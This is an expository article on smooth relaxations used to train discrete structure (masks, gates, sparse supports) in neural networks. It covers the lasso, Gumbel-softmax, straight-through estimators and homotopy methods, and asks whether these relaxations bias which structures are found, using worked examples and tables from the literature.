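# Smooth relaxations for learning discrete structure in neural networks, and whether they bias the structures found

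## Why hard choices are difficult to train and how they are softened

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for weights that make the network's errors small. Usually almost every weight ends up nonzero and most units respond a little to every input, which makes the network hard to interpret. Researchers who want a more interpretable network look for discrete structure, such as a few active features, a threshold that an input either passes or does not, or a small set of connections that performs the whole task. They often express such a choice as a mask, or gate, which is a number z that multiplies a weight or a unit. A value of 0 removes the weight or unit, and a value of 1 keeps it. The nonzero entries form the support.

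Standard training methods need quantities that vary smoothly, and a choice between 0 and 1 does not. The common remedy is to train on a relaxation, a smooth problem that replaces the discrete one, and then convert the result to hard choices. The two problems can have different solutions, so a relaxation may affect which structure training finds as well as how quickly it finds it.

### Gradient descent and the step function

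Gradient descent starts from a setting θ of the weights and a loss L(θ) that measures error. It computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and takes a small step downhill, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. In practice, each step uses a noisy estimate of the gradient from a random batch of data. Backpropagation computes the slopes by the chain rule, multiplying the slopes of all the operations between a weight and the loss. If any of these operations has zero slope, the weights before it receive no gradient through it.

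The gradient through a hard gate is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a learned score s controls the gate, with z = 1 if s > 0 and z = 0 otherwise. Moving s from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves z at 1 and the loss unchanged, so the slope is zero. The only exception is s = 0, where z jumps and has no slope. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, recall that this problem led the field to move from early neurons with a hard threshold to smooth sigmoid units.

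Trying every mask is infeasible, because n gates have 2ⁿ possible masks and networks have millions of weights that could each have a gate. Even 100 gates have about 10³⁰ masks. A computer that checked a billion masks per second would need about 40 trillion years, not counting the time to retrain the weights under each mask.

The hard gate can be softened to z = sigmoid(βs), where s is the gate's score, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β sets the sharpness. The slope with respect to s is βz(1 − z). When the gate is very sharp, little gradient reaches its score unless s is close to 0. At s = 0.5, for example, the gate has value 0.62 and slope 0.24 when β = 1, and value 0.993 and slope 0.066 when β = 10. When β = 100, the value differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²² and the slope is about 10⁻²⁰. 64-bit arithmetic rounds this value to exactly 1, so the computed slope is exactly 0.

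The area under the slope curve is 1 for every β, so raising β concentrates the slope in a band around s = 0. The band's width shrinks like 1/β, and the slope inside it peaks at β/4, or 25 at β = 100. The few scores near the threshold therefore get very large updates, and the rest get almost none. Annealing, which here means starting with a small β and raising it during training, lets most scores move before the band narrows, but whether they end up at the best hard solution depends on the problem.

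The sigmoid gate is one of five devices in wide use. Each buys a usable gradient at a different price.

### An L1 penalty

The oldest device leaves the gates out and penalises the weights themselves. In linear regression with target y, features X and coefficients b, the hard problem is to fit y with at most k nonzero coefficients, that is, with L0 at most k. The lasso solves a smoother problem instead:

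minimise ½‖y − Xb‖² + λ Σ|bᵢ|

The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm, and λ sets its weight. Because the penalty has the same slope λ however small a coefficient becomes, it pushes weak coefficients all the way to zero, but it pushes strong ones just as hard. For a single standardised feature whose unpenalised coefficient would be a, the solution is sign(a)·max(|a| − λ, 0). With λ = 1, a coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0 and a coefficient of 3 becomes 2, whereas an L0 penalty would have left the 3 unchanged. The L1 penalty therefore underestimates the coefficients it keeps, an effect called shrinkage.

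Shrinkage also changes which features are selected. If a feature's coefficient is too small, part of its effect remains unexplained, and the model adds correlated features to account for the rest. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) describes how, with noisy, correlated data, the lasso needs many nonzero coefficients to predict well, some of them on pure noise variables, and how a larger penalty λ removes these only by dropping true predictors as well.

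### A sigmoid or softmax with a temperature

For a choice among several options with scores s₁, …, sₙ, the counterpart of the sigmoid gate is the softmax:

zᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ corresponds to 1/β. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) derives the softmax in two steps. The first expands the set of allowed answers from single options to all weighted mixtures of them, which does not change the best achievable score. The second adds an entropy term that rewards spreading the weight across options, which makes the maximiser unique and a smooth function of the scores. With two options, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid.

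Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the rest of the network trains on a blend of all the options. This blend can behave unlike any of them. For example, an even mixture of an option that outputs −1 and one that outputs +1 outputs 0. Sparsemax, which replaces the entropy with a squared-length term, can produce exact zeros and sometimes a fully hard choice, but it also allows blends.

### Random relaxations

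Noise offers another route, because the probability of a random choice can vary smoothly even though the choice itself cannot. Give each option a positive weight αᵢ, draw a uniform random number Uᵢ for it, and compute Gᵢ = −log(−log Uᵢ), a draw from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the option with the largest log αᵢ + Gᵢ selects option i with probability αᵢ/Σⱼαⱼ. The picking step still has zero slope, so Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, put a softmax in its place:

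zᵢ = exp((log αᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log αⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

Jang, Gu and Poole independently arrived at the same formula in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), and both names, Concrete and Gumbel-softmax, remain in use. Rounding a Gumbel-softmax sample to its largest entry gives option i with the right probability at every temperature, but the relaxation changes the value that the rest of the network receives.

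At low temperatures the samples are nearly hard but the gradients vary wildly from draw to draw, while at high temperatures the gradients are steady but the samples are blends. Jang and colleagues anneal the temperature to a small value above zero. How small it can be depends on what works in practice. *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023) had to set a minimum temperature because the gradients diverged below it, and still had to clip occasional very large gradients above it.

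Maddison and colleagues warn that training may come to depend on information that rounding destroys. A hard choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, whereas a point between the options is a real-valued vector and can carry much more. Training may use this extra information if the temperature τ allows samples to cluster around such a point. They call the resulting loss of performance after rounding an integrality gap. They observed it when they trained a network of binary units to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. At high temperatures the units settled on intermediate values, and the hard version of the network did worse than the soft one. They prove that no cluster can form between the options when τ ≤ 1/(n − 1). This limit is cautious, since their best temperatures for 4 and 8 options were 1 and 2/3, well above the limits of 1/3 and 1/7.

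For masks, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, modified the two-option version so that a gate can be exactly zero during training. Their hard concrete gate draws a uniform u and computes

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/τ), z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The middle step stretches s from the interval (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1), and the clipping then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With log α = 0 and τ = 0.5, the gate is exactly 0 in about 23% of draws and exactly 1 in another 23%. The probability that a gate is nonzero has a closed form, sigmoid(log α − τ log(0.1/1.1)), and the sum of these probabilities over all gates is the expected L0. This sum is smooth in α, so it can be used directly as the penalty without shrinking the weights. However, a clipped draw passes no gradient to its gate, and the noise-free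 gate used after training, min(1, max(0, 1.2·sigmoid(log α) − 0.1)), is still a fraction whenever log α is between about −2.4 and 2.4.

### The straight-through estimator

Bengio and colleagues also described a method that keeps the hard choice and changes only the gradient. The forward pass computes z = 1 if s > 0 and z = 0 otherwise. The backward pass uses dz/ds = 1, as if the threshold were not there. A common variant uses the slope of a sigmoid or softmax instead. In code this is one line, z = hard + soft − stopgrad(soft), where backpropagation treats the stopgrad term as a constant. The two soft terms cancel in the forward pass, so z equals the hard value, but the gradient still passes through the soft term outside stopgrad.

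The straight-through estimator computes the true hard loss during training but does not use its true gradient. A gate's effect is the difference between the loss with the gate on and the loss with it off, but the estimator substitutes the slope of the loss at whichever setting the forward pass used. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) shows that, for random choices, the estimator equals on average a first-order approximation to the true gradient, so it is exact if the loss is linear in z. Stacking layers increases the error because each layer's approximation feeds the next, as Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi (2025) point out in *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*.

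Straight-through training can settle on the worse option even when there is only one choice to make. *AAC* (2026) gives an example in which the aim is to maximise an absolute value by choosing between option A, worth 2, and option B, worth −1. A is better because its absolute value is larger. With weight p on A and 1 − p on B, the soft objective is |2p − (1 − p)| = |3p − 1|. At p = 0.4 its slope is +3, towards A. But the hard forward pass selects B, and the absolute value has slope −1 at B's value, so the straight-through update is −3, towards B. The update is −3 for every p below one half and +3 for every p above it, so training ends with whichever option starts with more weight. A run that starts at p = 0.4 therefore ends with B.

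Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) argues that optimisation needs only a useful downhill direction, not an unbiased gradient, and reports success in its applications. In *Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants*, Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini interpret the backward pass as the slope of the step function averaged over noise in its input. On a standard image-classification benchmark, they found that the shape of the noise had at most a minor effect on accuracy, but the relative timing of the sharpening in different layers was essential. They did not examine whether the networks chose the same structure.

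The most direct evidence that training with a hard forward pass can still implicitly minimize a relaxed loss comes from a narrow case. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, analyses a two-layer network with binary activations that starts from zero, in a regime where its output is saturated. There the straight-through updates are exactly the steps of stochastic subgradient descent on a convex loss, (−y uᵀx)₊, where x is the input, y its label, u a single vector that stands in for the first layer, and the subscript plus sets negative values to zero.

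### Projection onto the k largest entries

The last device enforces the count directly. Let Hₖ(v) keep the k entries of v with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. Training alternates a gradient step with this projection:

b ← Hₖ(b − η∇f(b))

where f is the loss. The user sets k outright instead of hunting for a λ that happens to produce it, every iterate is exactly sparse, and the survivors suffer no shrinkage. Bertsimas and colleagues use a discrete first-order method of this type to find good starting points for an exact solver.

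They need the exact solver because the projection can get stuck. An entry outside the current support enters it only if a single gradient step lifts that entry above the smallest one inside. Early selections therefore tend to persist, and the procedure can stop at a support far from the best one. When the projection is part of a network, as in the TopK activation of some sparse autoencoders, the entries it discards receive no gradient through it.

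### Three errors called bias

The literature uses the word "bias" for several largely unrelated errors. Bias in a gradient estimate is the difference between the average of the estimate and the true gradient of an objective, so it depends on which objective is meant. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) states that the Gumbel-softmax gradient is unbiased for the relaxed objective but biased for the discrete one. The discretization gap is the change in performance when hard choices replace the smooth choices of a trained network; the integrality gap of Maddison and colleagues is an example. Structural bias is the tendency of a relaxation to favour some discrete structures over others that are as good or better under the hard objective.

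A small constructed regression shows structural bias in isolation. The target is y = (1, 1, 1). The features are the three axis vectors, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and two nearly parallel unit vectors, u and v, whose inner product is 0.94 and whose difference is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Both 5u − 5v and the sum of the three axis vectors fit y perfectly. The pair has the lower L0 penalty (2 against 3), but the axis vectors have the lower L1 penalty, because the absolute values of their coefficients sum to 3 and those of the pair sum to 10. The optimality conditions imply that the lasso selects the three axis vectors at every λ below 1, with coefficients of 1 − λ, and selects nothing at λ of 1 or more, so it never finds the pair. The gradients are exact and the unwanted coefficients are exactly zero, so neither gradient error nor rounding explains the failure.

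### How to test for structural bias

The cleanest test for bias compares the relaxation's answer with a known optimum, which has become practical for sparse linear models. The best-subset problem is NP-hard, and Bertsimas and colleagues note that the standard exact software could handle only about 30 candidate features. Their own method proved optimality with hundreds of features in minutes. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) reports solving a synthetic problem, with a certificate of optimality, in 151 seconds. The task was to choose at most 10 of 16,000 features, which allows about 3 × 10³⁵ subsets, and a leading commercial solver made no useful progress on it in two hours. The proof of optimality comes from branch and bound, which computes a lower limit on the loss of a whole family of subsets and discards the family if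 that limit is no better than the loss of a solution already found.

Several structures can have nearly the same loss as the best one, and a relaxation that picks any of them does little harm. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) extends exact search to collect the Rashomon set, which contains every support (set of selected features) whose loss is close to the best. Researchers can then check whether a relaxation chose a support outside this set, or repeatedly chooses from one small part of it. These methods depend on a convex loss and a linear model, so they do not carry over to deep networks.

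To test whether training recovers discrete structure, an experimenter can generate data from a known structure and hide that structure from the network. In *Understanding the Mechanics of SPIGOT*, Mihaylova, Niculae and Martins (2020) drew points from several clusters and labelled the points in each cluster with a different linear rule. Their network had to assign each point to a cluster and then apply a rule for that cluster, with only the final labels as supervision. They scored recovery of the clusters from 0 to 100, using the network's top-scoring cluster for each point, and reported medians over four runs.

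| Method | Choice during training | Accuracy, 3 clusters (%) | Recovery, 3 clusters | Accuracy, 10 clusters (%) | Recovery, 10 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True clusters supplied | hard | 92.40 | 100 | 88.50 | 100 |
| Softmax | soft | 93.15 | 66.88 | 86.45 | 75.07 |
| Gumbel-softmax | soft, with noise | 94.25 | 100 | 80.45 | 89.68 |
| Straight-through (identity) | hard | 92.60 | 100 | 84.50 | 94.48 |
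| SPIGOT | hard | 77.90 | 20.53 | 68.80 | 29.24 |

With three clusters, the softmax network recovered the true clusters badly, even though it was slightly more accurate than a network that had them. It blended the rules instead of choosing among them, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Gumbel-softmax, which is also a relaxation, recovered the clusters much better, plausibly because its noise makes a finely tuned blend unreliable.

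SPIGOT, in the bottom row, is a relative of the straight-through estimator that adjusts its surrogate gradient to respect the limits of the set of mixtures. Its forward pass is hard throughout, so its discretization gap is zero by construction, yet it found almost none of the planted structure. The gap compares a network with its own rounded copy, so it is zero whenever every gate is already at 0 or 1, regardless of which gates are on. Raising β to 100 in the sigmoid example would close the gap for nearly any set of scores. A small gap is therefore evidence that the gates are close to 0 or 1, but it gives no information about the supports that training passed over.

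Large networks trained on real data usually have neither a known optimum nor a planted truth to compare against. When Mihaylova and colleagues moved to language tasks with hidden parse trees, they had no correct trees and could report only accuracy, and SPIGOT now came first on sentiment classification. The remaining test is to train several relaxations of the same hard objective, with several random seeds each, and score every result under that objective. If the structures agree across seeds but differ between relaxations, and the hard scores are level, the relaxation is influencing the structure. If the structures vary as much across seeds as between relaxations, the problem probably has many near-equal solutions. Agreement between relaxations is weaker evidence that they are unbiased, since they can be biased toward the same structures. Results can also agree perfectly across seeds for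 the wrong reason, as in the constructed regression, where the lasso returns the same three features from every starting point.

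## What the theory of gradual sharpening guarantees

Training with soft gates and then sharpening them is a homotopy method, also called a continuation method. It solves an easy version of a problem, then follows the solution while deforming the problem into the hard one. This provably reaches the best solution for some classes of functions, but the conditions are strict, and a function with only two minima can violate them. On that function, the method settles in a wide minimum and misses a deeper, narrower one.

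### Averaging the loss over a Gaussian

Most of the theory concerns Gaussian homotopy. Let f(x) be the loss, where x is a vector of d numbers. The smoothed loss of width σ is

g(x; σ) = E[f(x + σu)]

where u is a vector of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The value at x is the average loss over a cloud of points around x, so dips and bumps much narrower than σ mostly disappear. At σ = 0 the smoothed loss is f itself, and under mild conditions a large enough σ leaves a single minimum.

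The algorithm uses a decreasing list of widths that ends at 0. It minimises g at the largest width, then runs a local search at each smaller width, starting from the previous answer. At width 0, it searches f.

An average of losses cannot be lower than the lowest loss, so this kind of smoothing never gives any point a loss below the true minimum. The lowest value of g over all x and σ therefore occurs at σ = 0, so Iwakiri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization*, treat σ as one more variable to minimise over. Their method updates x and σ in the same loop, and with a suitable schedule it needs about as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. But they prove only that it reaches a point where the slope of f is nearly zero, which could be a poor local minimum.

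### A bound on the final loss

Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, ask how high the loss can be at the end of the path. They assume that the path exists, meaning that a continuous curve of zero-slope points leads from the single minimum at large σ to some point x̂ at σ = 0. Their bound is

f(x̂) ≤ w₁f† + w₂√α

where f† is the minimum of the heavily smoothed loss, w₁ and w₂ are positive numbers that do not depend on f, and α is a property of f that they call its optimization complexity.

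The proof tracks the smoothed loss g along the path, where its slope in x is zero, so g changes only because σ changes. Gaussian averages such as g obey the heat equation, ∂g/∂σ = σΔg, where Δg is the sum of the second derivatives of g in x. A lower limit on Δg therefore limits how high the loss can be when σ reaches 0. Mobahi and Fisher derive such a limit from α, which measures how much fine ripple f contains. To compute α, they split f into waves of different frequencies and add up their squared strengths, with exponentially larger weights on higher frequencies.

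For a sum of Gaussian bumps that share a width w and have heights aₖ and centres xₖ, α is proportional to

Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼaₖ exp(−‖xⱼ − xₖ‖² / (2(2w² − c²)))

where c is a constant of the analysis, smaller than w. If the bumps are far apart, only the terms with j = k matter, so K equally deep wells give K times the value of one. The bound therefore weakens as wells multiply. It also stops depending on where the wells are, so α gives no information about whether the path ends in the deepest one.

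### When the path ends at the global minimum

A stronger guarantee comes from Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*. They point out that Mobahi and Fisher's guarantee has a fixed precision, which depends on f and does not approach zero. Their own method can get as close to the lowest loss as the user likes, provided that f meets two conditions. They average over a ball of radius δ instead of a Gaussian, and the conditions must hold at every radius:

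- **Centering.** When δ is halved, the minimum of the smoothed loss moves by at most δ/2.
- **Local strong convexity.** Within a distance 3δ of its minimum, the smoothed loss is bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least some fixed m > 0.

The algorithm starts with δ equal to half the diameter of the search region. At each stage it runs stochastic gradient descent on the smoothed loss, whose gradient it estimates by evaluating the gradient of f at randomly shifted points. It then halves δ and continues from where it stopped. By the end of a stage, the current point is within δ/4 of the minimum. Centering ensures that halving δ moves the minimum by at most δ/2, so the point is at most 3δ/4 from the next minimum. This puts it well inside the next bowl, which has radius 3δ/2, so descent from there leads to the new minimum.

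With high probability, the whole procedure comes within ε of the lowest possible loss in about 1/(m²ε²) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each halving of δ roughly quadruples the number of steps, so most of the steps come near the end.

A function can have many local minima and still suit this approach. Rastrigin's function, a standard benchmark, is a sum of terms x² − 10 cos(2πx), each a bowl with regular dips. Gaussian smoothing multiplies the cosine by exp(−2π²σ²) and adds only a constant to x². The smoothed function is convex once σ exceeds about 0.52, and its lowest point is at 0 for every σ. *Explicit and Implicit Graduated Optimization in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proves that Rastrigin's function satisfies a variant of the conditions of Hazan and colleagues.

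Iwakiri and colleagues object that the family includes only a small part of non-convex functions, and that it is difficult to check whether a given function belongs to it.

Hazan and colleagues also tried their method on a small neural network, with 30 hidden units, that classified handwritten digits. Ordinary training often stalled in a narrow valley of the loss, and averaging the loss over a radius of 7 made the valley disappear. When they restarted from a stalled point with a fixed radius, large radii reduced the error faster at first but left it much higher at the end than small radii did. Starting at 7 and shrinking the radius gave a much better solution than ordinary training. The experiment supports the claim that smoothing makes networks easier to train, but it did not compare the structures of the resulting networks.

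### A deep, narrow well and a shallow, wide one

A one-dimensional example shows how the method can fail. Put a Gaussian well of depth 1.0 and width 0.2 at x = 0, and another of depth 0.8 and width 1 at x = 4:

f(x) = −1.0·exp(−x²/(2·0.2²)) − 0.8·exp(−(x − 4)²/2)

The global minimum is at 0. Smoothing a Gaussian well of width w and depth a with a Gaussian of width σ gives another Gaussian well, with width √(w² + σ²) and depth a·w/√(w² + σ²). The narrow well therefore loses its depth much sooner than the wide one as σ grows.

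| σ | Depth of the narrow well | Depth of the wide well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.155 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

For very large σ, the smoothed loss has a single minimum near x = 3.2, the average of the two centres weighted by a·w. As σ shrinks, this minimum moves to 3.78 at σ = 2 and to almost exactly 4 at σ = 1. A second minimum, near 0, appears only when σ falls below about 1.16, and it becomes the deeper of the two only below about 0.155. By then the search is at the bottom of the wide well, and the procedure has no way to move it out. It ends at x = 4 with a loss of −0.8, although the other well reaches −1.0. A slower schedule would not help, because the search already tracks the first minimum exactly, and that minimum ends at x = 4.

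The centering condition in Hazan and colleagues' theorem rules out this jump. With averaging over a ball, the order of the wells reverses at a radius of about 0.25. The lowest point moves from near 4 at radius 0.4 to near 0 at radius 0.2, but the condition allows a move of only 0.2. The convexity condition also fails, because Gaussian wells flatten out a short way from their centres.

At large σ, the method ranks wells by depth times width, which is 0.2 for the narrow well and 0.8 for the wide one. In d dimensions, the formula for the smoothed depth raises the factor w/√(w² + σ²) to the power d, so the ranking at large σ depends on depth times the dth power of width. With the same depths and widths in ten dimensions, the wide well's advantage grows from a factor of 4 to almost 8 million, and the narrow well ranks first only when σ is below about 0.044. If only depth matters under the hard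 objective, this preference for wide wells is a structural bias. The preference might be welcome if wide minima were better for another reason, such as robustness to small changes in the weights, but that would be a different objective.

### Giving low losses more weight

Recent methods try to remove the preference for wide wells by averaging exp(−f/T), where T is a temperature, instead of the loss f. At low T, points with low loss dominate the average, so a well's depth matters more relative to its width.

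In the two-well example, restricted to a bounded interval, the narrow well has more total weight than the wide one when T is below about 0.12. At T = 0.05 it has about ten times as much, and the minimum of the heavily smoothed problem is then near the narrow well, which is the correct one. In ten dimensions, T would have to be below about 0.012 for the narrow well to have more weight.

The weighting helps only if the method samples the narrow well. Suppose the search is at the centre of the wide well and draws points from a Gaussian with σ = 2. In one dimension, about one draw in 90 lands within 0.2 of the narrow well's centre. In ten dimensions, with the centres still 4 apart along one axis, fewer than one in 100 billion land within 0.2 of it in every coordinate.

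The published guarantees for these methods differ in strength:

- Gal, Wu Fung and Haber (2026), in *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy*, criticise ordinary Gaussian homotopy for averaging good and bad regions uniformly. Their main theorems show that their smoothed loss equals a soft version of a known construction, the Moreau envelope, and that its gradient steps move towards a weighted average of nearby points. They do not prove convergence to the global minimum.
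- Yi, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence of Sampling-Based Nonconvex Optimization through Diffusion-Style Smoothing*, prove that wider smoothing enlarges the convex region around the global minimum but also shifts the minimum away from its true position. Lowering the width and the temperature together brings the search to the true minimum, up to sampling error and whatever smoothing remains.
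- Jang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization*, keep σ fixed and instead amplify the differences between good and bad values before averaging. With enough amplification, every zero-slope point in a chosen region lies close to the global optimum.

Yi and colleagues assume that most of the weight exp(−f/T) already lies near the global minimum and that f is strongly convex around it. They leave functions with several convex regions to future work. In tests on Rastrigin's function in 200 dimensions, their method reached an average loss of 1,703, compared with 3,644 for the cross-entropy method, an established alternative. The improvement was large, but the result was still far from the true minimum of 0.

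Jang and colleagues build on a method Xu published in 2025, which they describe as the first in this family with an approximate global guarantee. They reduce the number of steps from order d⁴/ε² to order d²/ε², where ε is the target for the squared slope of the smoothed function. The constant factor can be very large because it grows with the sixth power of the amplified optimum, and the amplification needed depends on f. Strong amplification also makes the gradient estimates noisy, and they partly offset this noise with a variance-reduction technique.

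### A decoy that the L1 penalty never drops

The L1 penalty is a different kind of relaxation. The lasso's loss is already convex, so local search finds its global minimum, and any mistake in the support comes from the relaxed problem itself. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, work out when such mistakes occur.

Suppose that only some of the features truly affect the target. Let C₁₁ hold the correlations among these true features, let C₂₁ hold the correlations between the irrelevant features and the true ones, and let s be the list of signs (+1 or −1) of the true coefficients. The irrepresentable condition requires

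|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ s| < 1

for every irrelevant feature. Zhao and Yu prove that if the left side stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the lasso finds exactly the right features and signs with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow. If the condition fails, that probability does not approach 1, even if someone could pick the best penalty weight λ afterwards for each dataset.

The simplest failure needs three features, all of unit length. Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated true features with coefficients of 1, so that y = x₁ + x₂. Let x₃ be a decoy that has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them and no effect of its own. Because x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, C₁₁ is the identity matrix, and the left side of the condition is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above 1.

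The optimality rule of the lasso shows why the decoy enters. Every selected feature with a positive coefficient must have an inner product of exactly λ with the residual, the part of y that the model leaves unexplained, and no feature may exceed λ in absolute value. If the lasso selected only x₁ and x₂, each would have an inner product of λ with the residual. The decoy's would be 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ, which breaks the rule. Solving the problem exactly gives the following:

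| Penalty weight λ | Features selected | Coefficients of x₁ and x₂ | Coefficient of the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or more | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 1.2 | decoy only | 0 | 1.2 − λ |
| above 0 and below 0.7 | all three | 1 − 1.43λ | 0.71λ |

The correct pair never appears on its own at any positive λ. Gradually lowering λ shrinks the decoy's coefficient but leaves the decoy in the support. Under the hard objective, the decoy is the best choice when the model is allowed only one feature, because it captures part of both true features, but x₁ and x₂ are the best choice when the model is allowed two.

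Whether the lasso selects the decoy depends on the signs of the coefficients as well as the correlations. If y = x₁ − x₂ instead, the sum is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso never selects the decoy. Zhao and Yu found the same contrast in a simulation with 1,000 data points. With two positive coefficients, the condition's left side was 4/3, and the lasso picked the decoy first and never dropped it. With one coefficient negative, a suitable λ excluded the decoy.

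The condition also explains why the lasso chose three axis vectors in the regression constructed earlier, even though two nearly parallel vectors could reproduce the target. If the parallel pair is the true support, the left side is 0.2/0.06, or about 3.3, for each axis vector, so the condition fails badly. If the axis vectors are the true support, the left side is only 0.3 for each of the parallel vectors, so the condition holds. The lasso can therefore recover the three-vector description but not the two-vector one, although both are exact.

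Zhao and Yu estimated how often the condition holds by drawing random correlation matrices. With 32 features, it held in 83.1% of draws when 4 were true, 22.3% when 8 were true and 1.3% when 16 were true. With 256 features, it held in 19.5% of draws when 32 were true and in none when 64 were true. Real features are not random in this way, and some regular patterns of correlation always satisfy the condition. The condition also holds if every correlation is well below 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of true features. For q = 10, this limit is only about 0.05.

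Zhao and Yu attribute the failure to shrinkage, which the correlated features compensate for. In their simulations, a best-subset search on the features that the lasso kept found the right model. They also suggest a penalty closer to L0, which would shrink large coefficients less.

Mobahi and Fisher describe such a stand-in for L0, the inverted Gaussian −exp(−b²/(2w²)) with a small width w. Adding 1 makes it zero at b = 0. With w = 0.1, the penalty is almost exactly 1 for coefficients of 0.5 and 3, so it barely shrinks either. But this penalty is not convex, so local search can get stuck again. They propose starting with a large w and reducing it. This is also a homotopy method and can follow the wrong path too.

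### Annealing towards 0 and 1

Smoothing a loss over continuous variables does not by itself produce discrete answers. Ichikawa (2023), in *Controlling Continuous Relaxation for Combinatorial Optimization*, anneals the discreteness itself. One test problem is to find the largest independent set of a graph, which is the largest set of nodes with no two joined by an edge. Each node gets a number pᵢ between 0 and 1, and the relaxed loss is

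−Σᵢ pᵢ + μ Σ₍edges₎ pᵢpⱼ + γ Σᵢ (1 − (2pᵢ − 1)²)

The first term rewards including nodes, and the second penalises including both ends of an edge. The third is largest in magnitude when every pᵢ is ½ and zero when every pᵢ is 0 or 1. When γ is negative, this term pulls the numbers towards ½ and makes the loss more convex. When γ is positive, it pushes them towards 0 or 1. Continuous Relaxation Annealing starts with γ = −20 for this problem and adds 0.001 to γ at every training step.

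Ichikawa proves that as γ goes to minus infinity, the loss becomes convex with its only minimum at ½ for every node, and that as γ goes to plus infinity, the minima converge to the solutions of the discrete problem. The theorem does not guarantee that gradually increasing γ from a very negative value leads to the best of those solutions.

Even a graph of two joined nodes shows the difficulty. With μ = 2, the lowest point stays at (½, ½) until γ reaches −0.25. Beyond that, the lowest points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the midpoint is unstable. Random noise determines which one the search reaches. Both answers are equally good here, but in a large graph, early choices like this could rule out the best set.

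The method worked well in practice. Ichikawa trained a graph neural network separately on each graph to compute each node's value pᵢ. The table gives the size of the set found as a fraction of the theoretical optimum, for random graphs with 10,000 nodes. The network results are for the better of two architectures.

| Method | 20 edges per node | 100 edges per node |
|---|---|---|
| Random greedy algorithm | 0.776 | 0.663 |
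| Greedy algorithm that uses node degrees | 0.891 | 0.848 |
| Network without annealing | 0.745 | 0.000 |
| Network with annealing | 0.963 | 0.924 |

The gain was smaller on a second problem, dividing the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. On seven standard graphs, the network reached 0.991 to 1.000 of the best known value with annealing and 0.980 to 0.990 without it. By the end of annealed training, every number was 0 or 1 to within 32-bit precision, so rounding changed nothing.

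Part of this improvement comes from the network being easier to train. On hard graphs, the network without annealing tends to leave out every node and then stop learning, which explains the score of 0.000. The negative γ at the start gives that answer a very high loss. The experiments measured the sizes of the sets but not which sets the method found, so they do not show whether annealing favours one kind of large set over another.

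### Why the theorems do not carry over to neural networks

A single soft gate is a smoothed hard gate. If a hard gate is on whenever s + σu > 0, where u is a standard normal draw, its average value is an S-shaped function of s/σ that closely resembles a sigmoid, so raising β in sigmoid(βs) is much like shrinking σ.

The theorems, however, apply to averages of the loss, whereas a soft gate averages the gate's value and then computes the loss once. Suppose that a network outputs z·w, where w is fixed at 2, the target is 1, and the loss is the squared error. The loss is 1 whether the gate is off (output 0) or on (output 2), so any average of the two losses is also 1. But a soft gate at z = ½ gives an output of 1 and a loss of 0, which is lower than a hard gate can reach. Methods that add Gumbel noise do average a loss over the noise, but they compute that loss on noisy blends of on and off,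 not on hard gates.

Annealing a gate also does not smooth the loss over the network's other weights. In Gaussian homotopy, σ smooths the loss along every coordinate of x, which for a network would include all the weights. Raising β changes only how the scores turn into gates, so a narrow valley in the loss over the other weights stays narrow.

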